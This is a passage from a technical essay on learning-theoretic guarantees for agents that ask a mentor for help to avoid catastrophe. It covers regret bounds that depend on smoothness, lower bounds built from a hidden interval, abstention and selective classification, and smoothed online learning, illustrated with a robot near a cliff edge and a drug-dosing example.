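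That choice can be improved, however. In one dimension, the learner's random queries number T^(3/4), while unfamiliar situations cause only about T^(1/2). The agent could reduce ε until the two are equal without changing the order of the total. In n dimensions this means setting ε = k^(−1/n), and the regret becomes

regret of order L · T / k^((n+1)/n)

again apart from logarithms. With the published k, the regret now vanishes if a is less than 1/(2n). If k is allowed to grow almost as fast as T, the limit rises to 1/n. One choice that works for every a below 1/n is k = T/log T. The price is that the share of steps with a query falls very slowly. The learner's random queries alone take up 7% of the steps at a million steps and still 3.6% at a trillion.

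| Dimensions, n | Published choice: a below | Same order of queries, smaller ε: a below | Queries almost proportional to T: a below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

If L rises with the square root of the number of readings, and there is one reading per step, a is exactly 0.5. This is tolerable only in one dimension with the largest query budget. In two dimensions, a must be strictly below 0.5. Exact answers at random points give a = 1, which is too large in any number of dimensions, and bisection raises L faster than any power of T.

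"Tolerable" is an asymptotic claim. For a single edge with L = √T, k = T/log T and inputs spread evenly over one metre, the constants in the proofs give a bound of about 4.8 at a million steps, which is vacuous, and 0.035 at a trillion.

The limits in the table also depend on σ staying fixed, which is doubtful for a robot that works close to the edge. If the baseline is spread evenly over 4 metres and the robot spends its time within a 4-centimetre strip, 1/σ is at least 100. The strip narrows if the robot works closer to the edge as its knowledge improves. If its width shrinks in proportion to 1/L, then 1/σ grows as fast as L, the regret contains L², and every limit in the table is halved.

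### A worked case in one dimension

For situations along a line, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm in an appendix to the 2024 paper. Its bound contains neither σ nor hidden constants and holds for any sequence of situations. The agent divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, where the designer chooses g. It queries once in each bucket it enters and reuses the answer there. After T/g steps in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half. It keeps using the old answer in the half where it queried, and it queries in the other half when it next gets there.

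Let K be the number of segments, meaning stretches over which the mentor's action stays the same. A single edge gives K = 2. Then

regret ≤ 2LKT/g²

with at most (diam + 4)g queries. A bucket can cause mistakes only if it contains a boundary between two segments. Each mistake in a new bucket costs at most L/g, and there are at most T/g of them before the bucket splits, so the cost is at most LT/g². After each split the buckets are half as long and the possible cost halves, so all the later splits together at most double the total. Multiplying by K allows for all the boundaries.

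With a million steps, a single edge, a line one metre long and g = T^0.8 (about 63,000), the agent makes at most about 315,000 queries. The table shows the resulting bound for three values of L and what it would take to bring the bound back to 0.001.

| L per metre | Bound on regret with g ≈ 63,000 | g needed for a bound of 0.001 | Limit on queries with that g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 63,000 | 316,000 |
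| 100 | 0.1 | 632,000 | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 | 1 (vacuous) | 2 million | 10 million |

At L = 100, the limit on queries is already greater than the number of steps, so it no longer shows that the agent becomes independent. At L = 1,000, there are twice as many buckets as steps, and an agent whose situations are spread along the line would query most of the time. (A single edge has only one boundary, and the proof counts boundaries, so all the regret figures could be halved. The limit on queries would still exceed the number of steps in the last two rows.)

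The actual risk can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose L is 1,000 because the edge is perfectly sharp and the surveyor stops one millimetre short of it. With g at 63,000, a bucket is 0.016 millimetres long. The robot never goes more than one bucket length beyond a place where the surveyor said "advance", so it always stays on solid ground and its regret is zero, while the bound is 1.

The gap arises because the same bound has to cover every μ that satisfies local generalization. As Plaut and colleagues point out, the agent never observes μ, so it behaves the same way whatever μ is. Under one possible μ, the risk starts to rise at the surveyor's stopping point, by 1,000 per metre. In that world a mistake can carry a 1.6% risk, and a handful would be dangerous. Entering a larger L leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged and only adds more dangerous worlds to those the bound must cover.

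### Where a better encoding puts the growth

The defence of local generalization was that a better encoding would separate a 3 mm spot on an X-ray from a 3.1 mm one. This defence matters because Plaut and colleagues also report a proof that, without local generalization or a substitute assumption, no algorithm can avoid catastrophe with few queries.

For a single edge, the defence works in theory. If the surveyor stops a millimetre short of the edge, L is 1,000 per metre. Stretching that millimetre to a length of 1, while leaving the rest of the line as it is, gives a new coordinate in which L is 1, however small the original margin was. A line of length D becomes only about D + 1 long, which barely changes the bounds, and σ stays the same because it does not depend on distances. The growth of L therefore no longer appears in the formula.

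The difficulty now lies in defining the distances, because whoever sets them has to know which millimetre to stretch. If the stretched strip is a few millimetres away from the true one, the true strip keeps its old length, and L in the new coordinate is still 1,000. The oracle that returns distances to the agent must therefore locate the strip with an error smaller than the margin. When L rises from 10 to 1,000, the required accuracy goes from 10 centimetres to a millimetre.

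A robot could try to build the encoding from its own belief, using x + p(x) as the coordinate, with x in metres. In this coordinate, p never rises faster than 1. The points 9.9 and 10.1 are 0.25 apart under the map's belief, and 0.7 apart after a laser reading narrows the belief to between 9.8 and 10.2 metres. If ε is 0.3, an answer from 9.9 is good enough at 10.1 before the reading but not after it. The robot has to ask again, so the growth in steepness reappears as repeated queries.

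Redrawing the coordinate requires only a modest number of repeated queries, because the whole line is never longer than D + 1 in this coordinate and covering it takes at most about (D + 1)/ε queries for each action. If the robot redraws the coordinate each time its belief narrows by half, ten redrawings multiply the number of queries by about ten, while L in metres grows a thousandfold. This looks much better than the limits in the table, but neither paper proves a theorem for it. Both use distances that stay fixed for the whole run, and a surveyor who knows more than the robot can still violate local generalization for the robot's belief. Redrawing also makes the robot rely more on that belief. With an ε of 0.3, the robot can go up to 30 centimetres beyond an old "advance" wherever it believes the ground is safe, so it could fall if its laser always errs by 30 centimetres.

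In richer situations, software may fail to recognise small differences that matter. Plaut describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right. They then tested several ways of deciding when the agent should ask for help. The more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow coin is a subtler change than researchers normally use to test such detectors. An encoding that separates a 3 mm spot from a 3.1 mm spot would have to detect changes at least as small.

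## Proofs for the case of no smoothness at all

When an agent knows exactly where a sharp edge lies, L is infinite and every bound with L as a factor is vacuous, but the agent may still be safe. Proving that safety is impossible requires constructing a world in which every algorithm fails, and whether such a world exists depends on which policies the mentor might follow. If the mentor's policy has a single edge, an agent can avoid every mistake with a few dozen queries, however large L is. But no agent can both query rarely and stay safe if the policy may contain one narrow exception in an unknown place.

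### Smoothness without a limit on policies

Plaut and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper that a finite L is not enough on its own when the mentor may follow any policy. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections and toss a coin for each one to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action is safe throughout the section. The wrong action is safe at both ends, but its risk rises at rate L toward the middle. Because both actions are safe where two sections meet, the coin tosses can be independent without violating local generalization.

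In a section where it has never queried, the agent can only guess. The chance that its guesses lead to catastrophe depends on the number of sections, f. If f is small, the agent can query in every section. If there are as many sections as steps, each mistake adds so little risk that even an agent that is always wrong avoids catastrophe with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. Plaut and colleagues therefore set f to about √(gT), where g is the number of queries. The risks from the wrong guesses then add up to a total on the order of LT/f, which grows without limit if the share of steps on which the agent queries goes to zero. The chance of catastrophe then goes to 1, although the mentor never takes any risk. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

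Even when L is only 1, small risks can add up to a likely catastrophe. Suppose the agent queries on 10,000 of a million steps and there are 20,000 sections. No single mistake carries a risk above 0.0025%, but the agent knows nothing about half of the sections. It guesses wrong there about 250,000 times and survives with a probability of about 4%.

A class of policies that allows all these combinations has infinite VC dimension. The theorems that guarantee safety exclude it by requiring d to be finite.

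### One hidden interval

Restricting the policy class is not enough either if L is unbounded. Theorem E.3, in the same paper's appendix, concerns a very simple class with VC dimension 2, in which the mentor takes action 1 inside one interval and action 0 everywhere else. The inputs are drawn uniformly at random.

A medical case fits this class. Suppose a blood test gives a number between 0 and 1. Patients whose number lies in one narrow range will die without a certain drug, which saves them but kills everyone else. The mentor is a doctor who knows the range, and the agent has to treat T patients with at most g queries.

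Plaut and colleagues again divide the line into f sections, with f much larger than g and much smaller than T. They pick one section at random and make it the range in which patients need the drug. Local generalization no longer applies, so they can make every mistake fatal by setting μ to 1 if the agent does what the doctor would do and 0 otherwise.

A query outside the chosen section rules out only the section it asks about, so the chance that g queries find the chosen one is at most g/f. Each section receives about T/f patients, and the chance that the chosen section receives none is about e^(−T/f). So the agent almost certainly meets a patient who needs the drug in a section it has never asked about. If it withholds the drug in all such sections, that patient dies. If it ever gives the drug in one of them, it is right only if that section is the chosen one, and the chance of that is at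 most 1/(f − g).

With a million patients and 1,000 queries, f is about 31,600. The queries have about a 3% chance of finding the range, about 32 patients fall within it, and the agent has about a 97% chance of causing a death. As T grows and the share of queries shrinks toward zero, the chance of a death approaches 100%. Noticing who survives would not help the agent, because it can learn this way that a section is harmless only after taking the risk.

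The proof works only if both kinds of mistake are fatal. If withholding the drug were always safe, the agent could withhold it from everyone and never query. The robot at the cliff does have a safe option: it can always stop, though it then takes no pictures.

Learning theory does limit the number of mistakes on random inputs like these, but in this world the first one is already too many.

### How many queries a large but finite L requires

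The hidden interval can also be used to limit how well any algorithm can perform when L is large but finite. The following calculation adapts Plaut and colleagues' construction but is not in their paper.

The proof divides the line into 2g sections, where g is the maximum number of queries the agent may make. The inputs are the midpoints of the sections, each appearing T/(2g) times, in random order. The mentor takes action 1 in one hidden section and action 0 elsewhere, always with no risk. Inside the hidden section, action 0 carries a risk of L times the distance to the nearer end. Outside it, action 1 carries a risk of L times the distance to the hidden section, up to a maximum of 1. These are the largest risks that local generalization allows.

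With at most g queries for 2g sections, the agent misses the hidden one with a probability of at least a half. Each time it then takes action 0 there, it runs a risk of L/(4g). Trying action 1 in sections it has not asked about doesn't help, because that carries at least the same risk everywhere except in the hidden section. Hence

regret ≥ ½ × T/(2g) × L/(4g) = LT/(16g²)

as long as L is at most 4g, the point at which a single mistake is certain to be fatal. The formula adds up risks, and while the total is small it is nearly equal to the chance of catastrophe.

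This has the same form as the published bound for one dimension, 2LKT/g². For a class that includes intervals, no algorithm can improve on that bound's dependence on L, T or the number of queries, so only its constants could be improved. An interval has K = 3 segments, and on a line of length 1 the published algorithm may make about 50 times as many queries as the calculation shows to be necessary.

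The same argument works in n dimensions, with the hidden region now one of 2g cubes with sides of (2g)^(−1/n). The regret is then at least of order LT/g^((n+1)/n). The agent with the smaller ε achieves this order, apart from logarithms, so the limits on how fast L may grow come from the problem rather than from that algorithm. If L grows as fast as T^(1/n) and the mentor's exception could be any small box, no algorithm can make both the regret and the share of queries vanish.

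So for these classes, a larger L loosens the bound and also requires an agent to ask more often to be safe in every world that L allows.

### A single edge

A single edge cannot go undetected in this way, because every point before a safe point is also safe, and every point beyond a fatal point is also fatal. Suppose the robot is ordered to drive to marks at random positions along the cliff path, and the surveyor's answers are exact. The robot never makes a mistake if it drives to any mark short of the farthest one it knows to be safe, refuses any mark beyond the nearest one it knows to be fatal, and asks about marks in between.

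It also asks very rarely. When the t-th mark comes up, the robot has to ask only if this mark is closer to the edge than all the earlier marks on the same side. At most two of the t marks are the closest on their side. The marks arrive in random order, so the newest is one of these two with a probability of at most 2/t. The expected number of queries is therefore at most

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

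which is about 29 for a million steps and 43 for a billion.

This argument doesn't use L, and the surveyor doesn't need to keep a margin. The robot's own belief still gets much steeper. After a million marks along the map's 4 metres, the robot knows as much as if it had asked about every one of them, and the average L is about 250,000 per metre. A bound based on L would have become useless long before then, but the number of mistakes stays at zero.

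The table compares the two classes for a million steps on a line of length 1. The middle column gives the fewest queries that could keep an agent's regret to 0.001, as calculated above. When L is infinite, every input has its own section, and the agent has to ask about 99.9% of them.

| L | One hidden interval: queries, at least | Single edge: expected queries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,900 | 29 |
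| 100 | 79,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 29 |
| Infinite | 999,000 | 29 |

The low count for the single edge depends on the inputs being random. An adversary could place every new mark between the last safe one and the first fatal one, and the robot would have to ask each time. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) let an adversary insert any number of inputs among random ones, and let the learner abstain instead of answering. For a single edge, they prove that the learner makes no errors and abstains on at most about 2 log T of the random inputs.

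These proofs do not count abstentions on the inserted inputs. If each abstention means a call to the surveyor, those calls use up supervision too. Even without an adversary, a robot that moves closer to the edge as its knowledge improves, to get better pictures, keeps entering the stretch where it has to ask the surveyor.

### Where the surviving policies disagree

The version space is the set of policies in the class that fit every exact answer received so far. The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which at least two of these policies give different answers. In *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014) analyse a 1994 rule by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, under which the learner asks about an input only if it lies in that region.

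For a single edge, the region of disagreement is the segment between the last input known to be safe and the first known to be fatal, and it shrinks with almost every answer. For an interval, the region hardly shrinks at first. As long as every answer has been 0, any point the agent has not asked about could still lie inside a tiny interval, so the agent has to ask about every new input. Once an input lands inside the interval, only the two ends remain uncertain and the region shrinks about as fast as it does for a single edge, so the agent makes nearly all its queries while finding the interval.

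A cleverer rule cannot avoid this without risking an error. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study the share of inputs on which a learner can answer if its answers must never be wrong. They prove that the best strategy is to answer exactly where all surviving policies agree. If two of them disagree about an input, either could be the true one, so any answer could be wrong.

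How many inputs the learner can then answer depends heavily on the policy class and the input distribution. For a finite class, the share of inputs on which it must abstain is at most on the order of the number of policies divided by the number of labelled examples. For some infinite classes there is no guarantee. For example, if the boundary between the two actions is a straight line in the plane, some input distributions force a learner that must never err to abstain on every input. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, the same learner can soon answer almost everywhere. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, show how to turn a learner that abstains into one that asks, which connects such results to the number of queries.

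Li, Littman and Walsh proposed an even stricter model called "knows what it knows", in which the learner may predict only when it is certain and an adversary chooses all the inputs. As Goel and colleagues point out, the number of abstentions can be as large as the number of possible inputs. If the cliff path has 4,000 positions a millimetre apart, an adversary can present them one by one from the safe end, and learning that one position is safe doesn't show whether the next one is. If the path is a continuous line, the number of abstentions has no limit.

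#### Two ways to measure the difference

The disagreement coefficient measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the learner gets more accurate. Take all policies that differ from the true one on at most a share r of the inputs, and let s be the share of inputs on which at least one of them differs from it. The coefficient is the largest value of s/r over all r above some minimum.

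For a single edge, a policy with error r places its edge slightly to one side of the true one. Together, these policies disagree with the true policy on a share 2r of inputs, so the coefficient is 2. For an interval of width w on a line of length 1 with evenly spread inputs, the coefficient is the larger of 4 and 1/w. The 1/w term arises because a policy can miss the true interval entirely, put a tiny one anywhere else, and still have an error of only about w. In the proof with the hidden interval, w is 1/f, so the coefficient grows with f.

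*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduces the star number, a measure that does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains a base policy and, for each point, another policy that differs from the base policy at that point and at none of the others. For a single edge it is 2, because moving the edge past a point also changes the answer for any points in between. For intervals it is infinite, because a tiny interval can single out any one point. The paper proves that the worst-case value of the disagreement coefficient over all distributions equals the star number.

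The VC dimension is similar for the two classes, 1 for edges and 2 for intervals, but the star number is finite for edges and infinite for intervals. Goel and colleagues cite Hanneke's proof that a learner that never errs can make its share of abstentions go to zero under every distribution of inputs only if the star number is finite. The number of abstentions is then at most the star number times log T.

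A minimum width for dangerous intervals is a useful intermediate assumption. Hanneke and Yang show that if every interval is at least w wide, the star number on a line of length 1 is about 2/w. For intervals at least a centimetre wide on a metre-long line, it is about 200, so an agent could avoid every mistake over a million random inputs with at most about 2,800 queries. With a minimum of one millimetre, the limit is about 28,000 queries. This assumption also restricts the world, but it sets a minimum size for dangerous regions without limiting how quickly the risk changes. Unlike a slope that comes from the agent's uncertainty, a minimum width stays the same however much the agent learns.

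### Allowing a few mistakes

Most work on abstention allows some errors, which makes intervals easy to learn. In a strategy described by Goel and colleagues, the learner looks at the nearest earlier input on each side of a new one. If both had the same answer, it gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains. For a single interval, the learner makes at most one mistake, when an input is the first to fall inside the interval. That mistake reveals where the interval is, so the learner is never wrong again, and its abstentions on random inputs grow only with the logarithm of T.

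In the medical example, that one mistake is the death. Learning from one mistake is fine for a spam filter, but a learner that must avoid catastrophe cannot use a strategy that discovers danger by encountering it.

For general classes, Goel and colleagues assume that the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs. It can then calculate the probability that the policies not yet ruled out allow every combination of answers on a few fresh random inputs. If this probability would stay high whichever answer the new input has, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that leaves the probability higher. Each mistake therefore cuts the probability by at least 40%, which limits the number of mistakes. With VC dimension d, the learner makes on average at most d² log T mistakes and 6d abstentions on random inputs over T steps. For d = 2 and a million steps, these bounds are 55 mistakes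 and 12 abstentions. An agent that can ask for help but cannot survive an error would need far fewer mistakes, even if it had to abstain more often.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, remove the assumption that the learner knows the distribution. They construct a class with VC dimension 1 for which every learner faces a trade-off over T steps. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the learner either to make at least T^α/32 errors or to abstain on at least T^(1−α)/2 of the random inputs, both on average. With α = 0, a learner that keeps its expected number of errors below 1/32 can be made to abstain on half of all steps on average. Single edges also have VC dimension 1 but avoid the trade-off, so VC dimension is again a poor guide to how often a learner must abstain to avoid errors.

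Their algorithm for general classes can balance the two at the order of T^(3/4) each over T steps, against an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 32,000 errors, which is good progress on ordinary prediction but doesn't help prevent catastrophe.

### When answers can be wrong

Proofs that rely on a version space assume that every answer is correct. Suppose the edge is at 10 metres and the surveyor wrongly says that a mark at 10.5 is on solid ground. The robot then treats everything short of 10.5 metres as safe and stops asking about it. It goes over the edge at the next mark between 10 and 10.5. A single wrong answer can remove the true policy from the version space, and the rule has no way to restore it.

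If errors are independent, the robot can repeat each question and go with the majority. With a surveyor who is wrong 10% of the time, 15 repeats bring the chance of a wrong majority down to about 0.003%. For 29 questions, this makes 435 queries and a total risk of about 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in risk takes only four or five more repeats per question, but the risk never reaches zero. Hanneke and Yang prove that with noisy labels, the number of queries any learner needs grows at least in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Their bounds for exact labels do not depend on δ. Repetition also doesn't correct an error that the surveyor makes every time.

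A different approach rules out a policy only when the evidence against it is strong. El-Yaniv and Wiener show in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that a learner with noisy labels can match the best policy in its class wherever it chooses to answer. The region where it abstains shrinks at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient and the kind of noise. In their bound, the region's size is at best on the order of 1/√m for m labels, compared with 1/m for a single edge with exact answers. Over a million steps, the number of abstentions would be in the thousands instead of about 29. The method is also hard to run because it must find the policy with the fewest errors on noisy data.

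Haze is a bigger problem, because the number of repeats needed for a reliable answer can grow fourfold each time the distance to the edge halves. After t random marks, the uncertain segment is about 1/t of the line, so an answer within it takes on the order of t² repeats. The chance of having to ask falls only as 2/t, so the expected number of queries per step rises with t. The robot could instead stop trying to locate the edge within the last few centimetres and treat them as forbidden ground. It would then need no more queries there, but it would never go as close to the edge as the surveyor would.

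## Error bounds based on average rather than maximum steepness

A steep edge has little effect on the average loss, the usual measure in learning theory, because it takes up little of the path. The risk rises from 0 to 1 only once at a single edge, so the average slope over a distance D is at most 1/D, however steep the edge is. When the laser reading raised L from 0.25 to 2.5 per metre, the average slope over the map's 4 metres stayed at 0.25, because the ramp became ten times steeper but also ten times shorter.

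### One edge and a grid of answers

Suppose a path is one metre long and the surveyor's advice changes from "advance" to "stop" at one point. The robot divides the path into cells of width ε, gets the surveyor's advice once in each cell and uses it throughout that cell. It then faces T situations at points chosen uniformly at random along the path.

Only the cell where the advice changes can cause errors, and each situation falls in that cell with probability ε. By local generalization, an error there adds at most Lε to the risk, and no error can add more than 1. The added risks over all T steps therefore sum to

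expected loss ≤ Tε · min(1, Lε)

This bound grows with L only until L reaches 1/ε. Beyond that it stays at Tε, even if the edge is perfectly sharp. The table uses a million steps and cells of 1/63,000 of a metre, about the same size as in the earlier worked example. The last column shows what the bound would be if every cell could cause errors.

| L per metre | Bound on expected loss | Bound if every cell could cause errors |
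|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 16,000 |
| 63,000 | 16 | 1 million |
| Infinite | 16 | 1 million |

If each error is a fall and the expected number of errors really is 16, the robot's chance of never falling is about one in eight million.

Smaller cells help the average more than the total. The average loss per step is at most ε, so it goes to zero as the cells shrink. With a sharp edge, the bound on the total goes to zero only if ε shrinks faster than 1/T, which requires more answers than there are steps. (The robot that asks only between the last safe mark and the first fatal one avoids this problem, but its method relies on there being a single edge.)

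### Average slope

A single pair of points can make L enormous even if the function is almost constant everywhere else. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, therefore replace L with an average. They define the local slope at x as the steepest slope between x and any other point:

Λ(x) = max |p(x) − p(x′)| / |x − x′|, over all x′ other than x

L is the largest value of the local slope Λ(x) at any input x. The strong average is the mean of Λ(x) over the input distribution. The weak average is the largest value of t · Pr(Λ(x) ≥ t) over all t, and it is never greater than the strong average.

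For a perfectly sharp edge in the middle of a one-metre path, the local slope at distance z from the edge is 1/z. The slope is therefore at least t within a distance 1/t on either side of the edge. If the inputs are evenly spread, an input falls in that region with probability 2/t, so the weak average is 2. The strong average is infinite. If the edge is a ramp of slope L instead, the strong average is 1 + 2 ln((L + 1)/2), which rises only from 1 to 27 as L rises from 1 to a million.

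*Bounded variation separates weak and strong average Lipschitz* (Elperin and Kontorovich, 2025) proves more generally that, for inputs spread evenly over a path of length 1, the weak average is at most twice the function's total rise and fall. A risk that rises once from 0 to 1 therefore has a weak average of at most 2, whatever the robot learns about the edge.

These averages can take the place of L in theorems about learning from random examples. Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023), in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, give an algorithm that estimates a function from N independent examples with exact values. If the strong average slope is A, the average error in n dimensions is at most of order

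A^(n/(n+1)) / N^(1/(n+1))

apart from logarithms and a constant that depends on n. In one dimension this is √(A/N). For the ramp with L at a million, a million examples give an average error of about 0.005, while the same formula with L in place of A gives 1, which is vacuous. With noisy values, the square root becomes a cube root.

The theorem limits the average size of the errors. An average of 0.005 could mean a tiny error everywhere or a complete mistake in one situation out of 200. Hanneke and colleagues' proof that the rate is nearly optimal uses a case with rare, large errors. For an error of 1% and an average slope of 1, it puts 99% of the probability on one isolated point and spreads the rest over about 100 points a centimetre apart, whose values are random. Each of these 100 points appears about once in 10,000 examples, so a learner with far fewer examples has to guess most of their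 values. The slope there is about 100, but those points are so rare that the average stays near 1.

The algorithm also ranks the examples by how steeply they differ from the others, discards some of the steepest as outliers and fits a smooth function to the rest. This does little harm on average. But the steepest examples for the robot are safe and fatal points that lie close together, and those are the examples that show where the edge is.

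The guarantee assumes that future situations come from the same distribution as the examples. If the robot spends its time in a strip of width w centred on the edge, because the pictures are better there, the weak average over the strip is 2/w, or 50 per metre for a 4-centimetre strip. If the strip narrows as the robot's knowledge improves, this average grows much as L does. Errors that were rare along the whole path can also be common within the strip.

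An adversary can do more damage than random inputs. Elperin and Kontorovich show that even with a weak average steepness of 3, the points at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a metre and so on can be safe or fatal in any combination. Random inputs seldom fall among the crowded points near zero, but an adversary can present these points one after another, and learning whether one is safe doesn't help predict the next.

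### Edges in different places

*Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (Balcan, Dick and Vitercik, 2017) studies how to choose an algorithm's settings when a slight adjustment can set off a cascade of different decisions. In each round, the learner picks a point and then sees that round's reward function. The function may jump, at places that can differ from round to round, but between jumps its slope is at most L.

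They call T such functions (w, k)-dispersed if every ball of radius w contains jumps of at most k of them. The learner chooses at random, favouring points that would have earned more in earlier rounds. Compared with the best fixed point in hindsight, it has

regret of order H · (√(Tn log(R/w)) + k) + TLw

where H is the highest possible reward in a round and R is the radius of a ball that contains all the points. At most k functions jump within a distance w of the best point, and each of those rounds can cost H. In the other rounds, being off by w costs at most Lw. L therefore no longer has to cover the jumps, and k limits how many rounds can be expensive.

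Suppose the robot visits a different cliff every day, with the edges spread evenly and independently between 8 and 12 metres. A picture's value rises steadily from 0 at 8 metres to 1 at 12 metres, so L is 0.25. A fall earns nothing. Over a million cliffs, about 500 edges lie within a millimetre of any given point. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, even the most crowded interval of that width exceeds this count by at most the order of √T. Ignoring constants, the regret is roughly 4,000, compared with the 250,000 that the best fixed stopping point earns.

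However, that stopping point is at 10 metres, where the robot falls off half the cliffs. The bound counts a fall as the loss of one day's picture, so the robot can fall half a million times and still have low regret.

In the proof, k depends on the peak density of the edges' positions. L was also a peak density, but of the robot's belief about one cliff. The density behind k describes how real cliffs differ from one another, so studying one of them more closely doesn't change it.

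If the robot visits the same cliff every day, all T functions jump at the same place. The theorem requires only that few functions jump near the best point, but if pictures keep improving up to the edge, the best point is at the edge. Then k = T and the bound is vacuous. An adversary can produce the same result by placing every edge close to one point.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that a limited adversary cannot cluster the jumps like this, even if it reacts to everything the learner does. If each function has one jump and the adversary must draw the jump's position from a σ-smooth distribution with a uniform baseline, an interval of width σ/√T contains at most about √T jumps, up to logarithmic factors.

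Total regret still generally grows with T. Balcan and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the order of √(Tn log(1/w)) + k, even if the functions are flat between jumps. *Sharp Root Anti-Concentration via Projective Incidence and Ordered Root Laws* (2026) bounds how many of T independent functions can jump within any short interval. The bound includes a term of order √(T log(TK)) however short the interval is, where K is the number of jumps per function.

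Another extension, *Canopy* (2026), applies dispersion to options arranged in a tree. Its regret is the usual amount for a smooth function plus a penalty that depends on the number of jumps. The algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it gives uncertain options a bonus so it tries them more often, and it increases the bonus where it has detected a jump. That makes sense when failures do little harm, but near a cliff it would encourage attempts where the risk changes most abruptly.

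### Inputs that nobody can aim exactly

The theorems on σ-smooth inputs don't use distances. Their bounds depend on σ and the VC dimension d instead of L, and they apply to the number of errors, with fatal and harmless errors counted equally.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, even if the answers follow no policy in the class, a learner can keep its regret to about

√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ))

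They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For inputs spread evenly over the 4-centimetre strip, σ is 0.01. With d = 1 and a million steps, the regret is then about 4,300, ignoring constants. It rises to about 4,800 if the strip is a hundred times narrower.

The strip's width matters so little because the errors of a weighted vote grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. For a single edge, T/σ evenly spaced candidate positions are enough. An input falls between the true edge and the nearest candidate with probability at most 1/T, so the best candidate makes at most about one error over the run.

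Haghtalab and colleagues handle an adversary that reacts to past inputs by showing that, with high probability, its T inputs can all be found in a pool of roughly T/σ independent draws from the baseline. Few draws in the pool fall between neighbouring candidates, so few of the adversary's inputs can either.

When the mentor's policy is in the class, this reasoning gives about d ln(T/σ) errors, compared with d log T + 1/σ in the bound that Plaut and colleagues use. With this smaller count, if the robot's strip narrows in proportion to 1/L, their regret bound grows as L times a logarithm instead of L². The earlier limits on how fast L may grow would no longer be halved. The regret bound still has a factor of L because L limits how much harm each error can do. If the edge is perfectly sharp, a robot that makes only 18 errors could still fall 18 times.

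The logarithm depends on knowing the baseline. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, constructs policy classes for which any learner that doesn't know it must make at least

min(√(dT(1 − σ)/σ)/12, T/24)

errors on average against some σ-smooth adversary, even if every answer is correct. The same paper gives an algorithm that matches this, apart from constants and logarithms.

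Computing time is another obstacle. In *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022) extend the logarithmic dependence to functions with continuous values, such as the risk itself. Their practical algorithms call a standard routine that fits a policy to data, and have regret that grows as a power of 1/σ. They also prove that any algorithm that relies on such a routine and commits to a policy before seeing each input needs computing time of at least about 1/√σ.

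The most recent algorithm, from *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the baseline, σ or T as inputs. At each step, it adds fresh random noise to the scores of past examples and then chooses the policy that fits best. Its regret is about d√(T/σ), even when the answers are arbitrary. The table compares these results for d = 1 and a million steps. All figures except those in the third row ignore constants.

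| Setting | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Known baseline, correct answers, single edge | 18 errors | 23 errors |
| Known baseline, arbitrary answers | regret of 4,300 | regret of 4,800 |
| Unknown baseline, correct answers, worst class | at least 830 errors | at least 8,300 errors |
| Unknown baseline, arbitrary answers, efficient algorithm | regret of 10,000 | regret of 100,000 |

The worst class need not resemble a cliff. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) finds that linear classifiers can be learned without knowing in advance how the adversary is limited. This includes the simplest linear classifier, a single edge on a line.

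Some limit on the adversary is still necessary. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) determines how weak that limit can be. There must be a fixed baseline distribution such that the share of inputs an adversary can put in a region goes to zero as the region's baseline share goes to zero. If no baseline has this property, there are infinitely many separate regions that can each receive at least a fixed share ε of the inputs. The adversary can then order the regions, hide an edge among them by binary search and force a number of errors proportional to εT.

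A robot can cause this problem without an adversary. Voitovych and colleagues point out that in interactive tasks a learner's own past decisions determine what data it collects. If the robot can stop exactly where it chooses, its position has no density, so σ is zero and these bounds no longer apply.

Execution noise restores them. If the error is normal with standard deviation τ, the density of the robot's position is at most 0.399/τ, and so is L. Relative to a uniform baseline over 4 metres, 1/σ is about 16 when τ is 10 centimetres and 160 when τ is 1 centimetre. Making the robot ten times as precise raises the upper limit on L tenfold, but raises ln(T/σ) over a million steps only from about 17 to 19.

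## Guarantees read directly from the agent's beliefs

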